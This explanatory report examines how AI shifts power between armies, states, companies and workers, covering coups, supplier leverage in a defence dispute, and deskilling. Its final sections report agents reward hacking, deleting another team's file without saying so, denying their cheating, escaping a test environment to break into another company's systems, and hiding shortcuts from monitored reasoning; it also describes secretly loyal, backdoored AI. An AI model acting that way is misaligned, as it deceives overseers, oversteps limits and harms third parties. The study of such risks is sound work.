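In the earlier example, AI raised an army's strength from 100 to 150, but losing the AI would reduce it to 60. If a rival adopts AI with the same results, the two armies are still evenly matched. Before they had AI, neither could have gained much by attacking the other's computers. Now whichever army disables the other's AI first will fight with a strength of 150 against 60. In a crisis, each has a reason to strike early, both to exploit the enemy's dependence and to use its own systems before it loses them. This could start a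 war that neither government wants.

The danger is smaller if an army can manage without its AI. If both sides kept enough practice to fight at 100 without it, a successful first strike would leave the odds at 150 to 100. The danger is also smaller if the attacker can't be sure the strike will work. Russia launched cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, and many experts expected such attacks to play a decisive part in the 2022 invasion. Withers (2025) notes in *Tipping the Scales* that their part was modest. Sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, so they are hard to coordinate with an invasion. If AI did this work, Schneider's paradox could become more dangerous.

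### Machines against insurgents

A technology can strengthen an army against one opponent and weaken it against another. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), the political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson blamed motor vehicles for this decline. Soldiers who drove out from a supplied base met far fewer local people, and learned less, than soldiers who marched on foot and had to deal with locals to get food. An army that can't tell insurgents from civilians punishes the wrong people, and some of those people then join the insurgents.

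Lyall and Wilson collected data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. The more mechanised a state's army was, the more likely the state was to lose. States also lost more often if they were foreign occupiers or if the insurgents had outside support, but rough terrain made no clear difference. They then compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne, which had fewer vehicles than the 4th Infantry Division and more contact with local people, did better against the insurgency.

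Smith and Toronto replied in *It's All the Rage* (2010) that mechanisation doesn't explain these outcomes. There are good reasons to doubt that it is the only cause. A country may own thousands of tanks but send light infantry to fight insurgents, so the number of vehicles in its whole army is only a rough guide to how it fought. Armies also acquired vehicles in the same decades that nationalism spread and empires collapsed, and statistics can't fully separate their effects. In the Iraq comparison, the 4th Infantry Division was responsible for Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where any division would probably have met fierce resistance. Wilson had also been a planner for the 101st, which may have biased the comparison.

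The mechanism remains plausible even if Lyall and Wilson overestimated its effect, and it could apply to AI. An army that replaced its patrols with drones and software might become better at destroying tanks while learning even less about the villages it occupied. But AI could also have the opposite effect, for instance by translating for soldiers on foot. Insurgents would try to fight wherever the army's AI was least useful.

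### Four contests in future wars

The think tank RAND examined several such contests separately. Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, considered how AI might affect the balance between

- quantity and quality
- hiding and finding
- centralised and decentralised command
- attack and defence in cyberspace.

They suggest that the American military look for ways to use AI that rely on mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Mission command means that a commander sets the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Cyber resilience is the ability to keep operating while one's networks are under attack.

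This advice fits poorly with a plan to win with a few superb, centrally controlled machines. Burdette and colleagues think the military may have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI, the kind of reorganisation Horowitz thought leading powers found hardest. If mass becomes more important, a country that can manufacture huge numbers of adequate drones may gain more than one with slightly better software. And if AI helps armies deceive each other, it may not make submarines and missile launchers as easy to find as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. The RAND assessment is preliminary, and no war has yet tested it as a whole.

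### Attack and defence in cyberspace

A short lead is most useful where attackers have the upper hand, because the leader can strike before its rivals catch up. Where defenders have the upper hand, rivals can usually hold out until they catch up. In cyberspace, attackers have traditionally had the structural advantage, because a defender has to protect every system while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Withers judged in 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because it let them watch more systems and respond at once, but he gave three reasons why this might change.

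The first is cost. Suppose a thorough AI inspection costs $10,000 per system. A company with 1,000 systems would pay $10 million to inspect them all, but an attacker could inspect 20 for $200,000 and hope that one was weak. If the price fell to $100, the company could afford to inspect every system for $100,000, though it would still pay fifty times as much as the attacker. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. This helps defenders, but the newest models, which find weaknesses that older ones miss, remain expensive to run.

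Withers also expected AI to carry out whole attacks without human involvement, which would remove the delays that limited Russia in 2022. He thought unreliable AI would hurt defenders more than attackers, because a hospital can't let a defensive system shut down its wards by mistake, while some attackers don't care what else they break. He considered all of this unsettled, because governments and companies can still decide which tools to develop and who gets them first.

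Events in 2026 have not settled the question either. In early October, according to Stewart, Epoch AI's data showed no rise in cyber incidents since Anthropic released Fable 5. Later that month, researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also thought that the strain on the people repairing the flaws looked like "the system working". Disclosing a flaw helps whichever side acts on it first, though attackers can use it only until defenders repair it, and the repair is permanent.

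If the companies with the best closed models let defenders use them first and keep attackers out, defenders have perhaps four to seven months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download an open-weight model equally good at finding them. That is enough time for a software company that repairs its products within weeks, but a hospital that takes eight months to install the repairs would still have the flaws when attackers get such a model.

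## Who inside the group holds the power

A state may keep its lead over every rival while most of its citizens lose power, and the same can happen to a company's staff. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their plans, and those people could refuse. If AI does the work instead, the group may achieve more while most of its members lose their best means of influencing it.

### The power to refuse

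In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the military's drone-video programme, and about a dozen resigned. Google needed its engineers, who could easily find other jobs, and decided not to renew the contract.

Soldiers have also stopped their leaders by refusing to act. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

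Open refusals are rare, partly because leaders anticipate them. A general who expects his officers to disobey an order may never give it, and a government that needs tax inspectors has to keep them reasonably content. People therefore have some power over their leaders even if they never refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues fear that whole societies could lose this power gradually, but a small group might also take it away deliberately.

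### Coups that need few people

A plot to seize a government has fewer ways to fail if AI replaces some of the people it needs. Suppose it needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is only about 12%. If AI replaces 17 of them, the chance that the remaining three all cooperate is about 73%. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others to refuse, and early signs that the plot is succeeding may encourage them to join.

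Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry most about three situations:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that answer to him personally. He can then order them to arrest judges or ignore an election result, which many of the people they replaced would have refused to do.
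- **Secret loyalty.** Insiders at an AI company train a system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. The system passes its tests and the army adopts it, without knowing whose orders it will follow in a crisis.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and they use it before others can respond.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how these dangers could combine. Auditors whose own AI is much weaker may not be able to detect a secret loyalty. AI systems that help build their successors could also pass the loyalty on, so insiders might tamper with a system years before the army used one of its descendants.

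Nobody has carried out a coup using AI, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Armies may also be careful about giving AI control of weapons, although a dangerous rival could make them hurry. But plotters would not have to automate a whole army. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized power after persuading other forces not to intervene. AI could then help the plotters run a country whose officials won't cooperate.

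The same change could concentrate power without a coup. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. An organisation that size has to persuade many people that its work is at least acceptable, but a few owners with a large enough AI workforce would not have to.

A plotter also has to trust the AI. If he suspects it doesn't reliably do what its makers intend, he has reason to fear it will turn on him next. This might deter a cautious leader, but it is poor protection against one who is overconfident or about to lose power anyway.

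### An advantage abroad is also an advantage at home

Katzke and Futerman address a version of this argument to people who want the United States to build superintelligence first in order to protect democracy. Whoever controlled such an AI, whether a company, the leader of a government project or part of the security services, could also overpower the rest of the country. Democracy's survival would then depend on their goodwill and competence.

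A state could try to restore the power to refuse orders by building it into the AI. Katzke and Futerman think such a system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Writing those principles would take public debate, which is difficult to hold during a secret race. Whoever wrote them would also gain power, because they would decide which orders the AI refused.

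### Karpathy's case for individuals

Electricity, computers and the internet reached governments, armies or companies before they reached ordinary people. In *Power to the people* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that chatbots had reversed this order and gave three reasons why individuals gained more from them than organisations did.

Karpathy's first reason was that chatbots knew a fair amount about almost everything but were rarely as good as an expert. An organisation already employs lawyers, engineers and analysts, so a chatbot makes it only somewhat better at things it can already do. But one person is an expert in at most one field, so a chatbot lets her write an app or make sense of a contract for the first time. His other reasons were that organisations have complicated systems and legal duties that leave little room for mistakes, and that bureaucracy,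 retraining and internal rivalries make them slow to change.

An American defence official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it reflects the department's restrictions as much as Claude's quality. The department's own AI platform did not let the official build agents or use AI inside an email inbox.

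The first of Karpathy's reasons has weakened since he wrote. Agents that finish a day's work alone can give a company the equivalent of extra staff, as well as help its experts. A company usually has more work for extra staff than a person at home does.

Karpathy expected individuals' advantage to last only while money could not buy much better AI. In 2025 Bill Gates used the same ChatGPT as everyone else. Karpathy thought this could change if developers built larger models, used more computing for each answer or ran several models together. Distillation would counter this by making small, cheap models more capable.

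As of late 2026, his condition is only partly met. Raschka calculates that the best downloadable model is about three months behind the best public ones, and the price of a given level of performance is falling quickly. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but someone with little money can still use an AI nearly as good as a billionaire's.

However, people with more money can get far more work from the same model. Sumner's conversion of Bun used about $165,000 worth of computing, which would take someone spending $20 a month on AI almost 690 years to match. The extra computing also made the work more reliable, because agents could check one another's work. As an Anthropic employee, Sumner also had access to a model that the public could not yet use. 80,000 Hours expects far fewer people to have access to the best systems if those systems become more dangerous or competition between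 developers weakens.

Karpathy and the writers who fear coups also mean different things by power. He describes people gaining the ability to do more, while they describe people losing the ability to stop their leaders, and both could happen to the same person. A tax inspector might use AI to start a small business in the evenings while her office's AI takes over her job. She would then no longer be in a position to refuse an order to harass the government's critics.

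### Smaller and flatter startups

New companies have no existing hierarchy to dismantle, so AI's effect on power inside an organisation may appear in them first. *AI-Native Firms* (2026), a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares startups built around AI with other startups of the same industry and age. It covers companies from Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises startups, and American companies that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024.

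The AI startups were 25% smaller than the other startups. Engineers made up a 13% larger share of their staff, and managers and entry-level workers each made up a roughly 15% smaller share. Their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter, yet investors valued them about as highly as the others.

By these figures, if an ordinary startup has 100 employees, including 40 engineers and 20 managers, a similar AI startup would have 75, including about 34 engineers and 13 managers. Engineers make up a larger share of the AI startup's staff, even though there are fewer of them. The AI startup is also worth about a third more per employee.

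None of this shows who makes the decisions. In one such company, the 34 engineers might each be so hard to replace that the founder has to consult them about everything. In another with the same organisation chart, if someone objects, the founder might give their work to an AI agent the same afternoon. To tell these companies apart, researchers would need to know who owns the shares, who can overrule the founder, and what happens to employees who refuse an assignment.

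The valuations are also hard to interpret because investors were eager to buy into AI during much of this period and may have paid extra for companies labeled as AI. Even if the companies are as valuable as they look, the gain may go to investors rather than staff. The people who lose most may be those the startups never hired, especially beginners, and they don't appear in any company's records.

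The lower share of managers doesn't fit one possibility 80,000 Hours considers, that companies become top-heavy as more managers oversee AI agents. But an engineer who directs ten agents may be doing a manager's job without the title. If so, a company with fewer layers of people could still have more layers overall once its AI agents are counted.

The working paper finds that building AI into the product is a primary way these startups grow without large teams, more so than adding AI tools to existing work. If a startup rents the model its product runs on, everyone in the company, including the founder, depends on the supplier.

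### What a supplier can do

A supplier can change its AI, restrict what customers do with it or withdraw it. The supplier might also influence its customers' decisions covertly.

80,000 Hours illustrates this danger with an invented company, Apex AI. The US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict disaster, and he drops the idea. The AI systems are subtly serving Apex, and weaker models can't detect this.

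Real customers can compare advice from rival suppliers, which gives them some protection. But a group that lets one company's AI both draft and evaluate its plans relies heavily on that company's honesty.

### The defence department and Anthropic

In 2026 the US defence department fought with Anthropic over how much control a supplier should keep. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, later told reporters that the department had made the mistake of becoming "solely reliant on one model".

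Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, draws on a later court opinion to describe the company's dispute with the defence department. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to insist on "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and this made Michael doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

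The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in what Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of its technology, and the company refused the day before. Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a product on security grounds. The government had also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's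 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August the California court set aside one of the designations. It called the government's evidence "slim". It also called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the department could go on removing Claude and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

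On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

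### Who depended on whom

The appeals court's reasoning matters to anyone who rents AI. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude. The majority replied that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't use old versions forever. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but thought the law applied to "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Any company that keeps updating its models can change their behaviour in the same way. A customer can escape this power only by keeping a fixed copy, which will fall behind newer models.

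The department still got rid of Claude fairly quickly. On 6 March it ordered the removal to be finished within 180 days, by 2 September. Vincent reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers. He also said military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. Michael was on one side of the dispute, so he had reason to make the change sound easy. But the department clearly had alternatives, which limited Anthropic's power over it.

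But six months is a long time in a war. Segal, who studies technology and security at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran when the department designated Anthropic a risk. Anthropic never switched Claude off, and the department chose when to stop using it. The case therefore doesn't show how the military would have coped if its only supplier had suddenly withdrawn.

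Government customers also have powers that a private company lacks. The defence department could threaten its supplier's business with other companies, while the invented company Marlow Claims could only pay its supplier's higher fee or look for another supplier. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that when the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion during the case, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI during a war.

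Whether Anthropic's refusal protected the public is a separate question. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, sided with the department against the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that a military can't plan reliably if a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". There is also a democratic case for his position, since voters can remove a government but have no vote on Anthropic's terms.

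Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, thought Congress had meant the law to address sabotage and deception, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If suppliers can't refuse, and their AI replaces soldiers and analysts who could have refused, the department's leaders face two fewer checks on their power.

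If a law specified what military AI must refuse to do, neither Anthropic nor the defence secretary would make that choice. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI to follow the law and writing contracts that give no single party too much influence. But existing law may not cover what AI makes possible, and in secret operations few people would know whether the AI had followed the law.

### Laboratories as rivals to states

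Segal thinks the largest technology companies resemble countries in some ways. The American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in 2025, whereas private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they help explain why companies understand the newest models better than their regulators. Segal adds that companies could set technical standards before governments act, or cut weaker states off from models and computing power during a dispute over tax or regulation.

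He thinks the balance of power between AI companies and the American state is unsettled, and cites the fight over Claude as evidence. The fight also shows how much the balance depends on which state is involved. The United States could exclude Anthropic and turn to several other American suppliers, but a small country that runs its tax office on one foreign company's AI cannot make a comparable threat.

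AI companies are still far from overtaking states in wealth. No company earns even 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours. If one reached 1% and then doubled its income every year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, it would need about seven years to earn more than everyone else combined. It would have to keep finding customers, chips and electricity, and persuade governments not to tax it heavily or take it over.

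### Concentration or dispersion

If automating AI research accelerates progress, the first developer to do it might gain a large lead and keep its best models private. Everyone else would then have to accept whatever access it offered. If progress is steadier and rivals stay a few months behind, customers can switch suppliers, so no single developer can dictate terms for long.

Power could become concentrated even if everyone could afford AI. Suppose that 100 million citizens can each run one agent, while their government can run 50 million. The citizens have twice as many agents, but the government's can all act on one plan. Before the citizens could act together, they would have to learn what the government was doing and agree on a response. AI could help them do this by summarising public records or finding common ground between opponents. It could also prevent them from doing so if most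 people relied on AI advisers that favoured the government or the company that made them.

Power inside a group also depends on how many people's consent its leaders still need. A state could require human officers to authorise the use of force and human officials to sign arrest warrants, and it could buy AI from several suppliers so that no one company's insiders controlled it all. The officers and officials would keep some power to refuse only if they had time to consider each decision and could say no without losing their jobs. The rules would also make the state slower than a rival that had dropped them, so its leaders could say that national defence required removing them.

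## Whether adopters can still correct their systems or do without them

A group can correct its AI as long as its people can judge the work and the AI follows their instructions. An officer who has to authorise every use of force, for example, can stop an AI's mistake only if she recognises it and the system stops when she refuses. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators lose skills they don't practise, and the enrichment paradox model simulated such a loss. Researchers can now look for this loss in people who work with AI.

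### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this rate at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

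The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the true fall could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years of experience.

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no more than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of such systems by comparing AI-assisted doctors with doctors whose unaided work had already deteriorated.

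The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. But detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest at the start, which would also happen if those clinics had had an unusually good autumn. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another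 possible cause.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

A Norwegian trial tested whether such an effect lasts (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). In the trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian and Polish rates are not directly comparable.

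| Examinations that found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, all experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian doctors, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian doctors, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after giving up AI than before having it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI for good. That would reassure a hospital that tries a product and returns it. But if a hospital keeps its AI and the system fails, its doctors, like the Polish ones, will have been using it recently.

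The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. Its imprecise estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase came on average 17 months after the first, and what the less experienced doctors learned in the meantime could have hidden any harm caused by the AI.

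### Performance with help and skill without it

The Polish doctors learned their skills long before they had AI. People who have AI from the start may never acquire those skills at all. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from losing a skill, and reviews experiments that tested people with AI and then again without it.

In one study, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Unrestricted access to a tutor built on GPT-4 raised practice grades by 48%, but in an exam without the tutor, students who had used it did 17% worse than those who had never had it. In another study, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those who did not scored 67%. In a third, 1,222 people did short arithmetic and reading tasks. Those who had an AI assistant for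 ten minutes and then lost it solved fewer problems than people who had never had one, and they gave up more often.

Riva and colleagues also looked for evidence on the other side and found a good deal. A second version of the mathematics tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions, largely avoided the harm. In a trial with 194 physics students, students learned more in less time with an AI tutor designed for teaching than in a well-taught class. Undergraduates who studied a new topic with ordinary AI did better on unaided tests, including a week later, especially if they had asked the AI to explain things instead of writing for them. When a company gave 5,172 customer-support staff an AI assistant, the staff resolved 15% more issues per hour and kept part of that gain when the assistant was out of service.

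The experiment most relevant to the worry about "capability debt" involved 133 patent lawyers. Over three months, AI improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors'. On a later task without AI, lawyers who had used it still did better than those who hadn't, but the advantage was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no gain on average. A law firm that looked only at the AI-assisted drafts would have wrongly concluded that its juniors were catching up in skill.

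These experiments tested individuals, and most lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks. None followed a firm until the last people who had worked without AI retired. They do show that the way people use AI affects their skills, so a group that wants to keep its skills has some control over whether it does. But hints and explanations take longer than finished answers, and a manager who counts finished work will be tempted to drop them.

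People need less skill to correct an AI than to replace it, but they must be right when they overrule it. Riva and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI.

A reviewer who reduces errors when an AI is often wrong can add errors once the AI improves. Suppose an AI gets ten cases in 100 wrong. A reviewer catches half of these errors but also wrongly overrules 3% of the correct answers, so errors fall from 10 to about 7.7. If the AI improves and gets only two cases wrong, the same reviewer catches one error but introduces about three, so errors rise from 2 to about 3.9. Her employer would have good reason to remove her, but would then have no reviewer if the AI began to make a new kind of mistake.

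### Papers their authors may not understand

Theoretical computer scientists ran into a version of this problem in 2026. AI had made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for people who don't understand the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, worried in *Explaining the New Policies* about a flood of papers and about speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

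STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. They adopted the rules, and the list of submissions still reached 1,665.

STOC now allows nobody to put their name to more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. The STOC call for papers requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the work. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains it. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

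Under this last rule, human understanding is worth having in addition to a correct proof. AI can help reviewers check a proof, but a field whose members can't explain why a result matters or what to try next has lost some of its ability to decide what its AI should work on.

The video is a modest safeguard because reviewers don't have to watch the talks, and watching all 1,665 would take between 555 and 830 hours. An author can learn to explain a proof that she could never have found, so the video tests whether she can judge the work, not whether she could do without AI. The organisers call their rules experiments and won't announce the accepted papers until February 2027. The rise in submissions doesn't show how many authors failed to understand their papers.

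STOC can insist on all this because researchers want its approval. If Marlow Claims made its assessors explain every AI-written damage report on video, the insurers that hire it would probably go to a faster competitor.

### How often agents cheat

Even an expert reviewer is little use if the AI ignores instructions or misrepresents what it did. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and agents sometimes learn to pass the checks without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, though "cheating" needn't imply that the agent understands it is doing anything wrong.

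In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For the cheating test, researchers put 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculated the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

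| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places in a ranking of how often AI agents cheat, while several open-weight models were among the worst. An adopter that is afraid of depending on a supplier can run a downloaded model that nobody can take away, but that model may be much less likely to do what it is told.

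Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many tasks. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks and a project consists of 100 tasks, the chance of at least one cheat is about 55%. Gray Swan's scenarios are not a random sample of office work, so the rate in a real company could be higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, which may be wrong when agents work together.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how cheating starts and spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The cheating also carried over to new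 problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company that catches one agent cheating therefore has to keep the others from seeing what it did. Letting agents review one another's work without automatic tests like Bun's is also risky.

Clear instructions can reduce cheating by AI models but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which 22 models attempted cybersecurity tasks. The strictest warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more. Without any warning, the models appeared to solve 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An adopter that trusted the first figure would have overestimated its own capability by more than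 half.

Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable remedy. All five leading models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

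In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents caused damage outside the laboratory when they escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to InternetUA, they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. An agent can evidently escape its owner's restrictions while pursuing a trivial goal.

### Shortcuts that drop out of sight

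Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a supervisor can read what they plan to do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training mistake that made this reasoning less informative. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well.

Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% before the mistake to 36.4% after it. A supervisor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the unmentioned shortcuts and thought that the training was working very well. The penalty had partly taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts. Google gives this as a reason why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

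Here a company weakened its own ability to correct its AI while trying to make the AI behave better, and this didn't require the AI to be hostile. The same could happen to an adopter. If a bank marked down its AI agents whenever their notes mentioned skipping a check, the agents might stop mentioning it but skip just as many checks.

Google built tests to tempt Gemini 4 Argon into sabotaging the systems that monitor it for safety. The model did not sabotage them, though in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading. The sabotage result is direct evidence about the kind of disobedience that matters most for control, because an owner whose monitoring still works can find and repair other faults. However, the tests covered only the temptations that Google thought of.

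### Waiting for control

An owner that finds a fault also has to be willing to stop and repair it. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment first. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

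Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make AI more capable. It is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project's median estimate was that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about a twentieth of the length of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

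The estimate of two or three days measures only the postponement. It would be a poor measure of the benefit if Anthropic used the six weeks to fix something that would have been much harder to fix in a finished model. Anthropic might also spend that time on improvements that make little difference.

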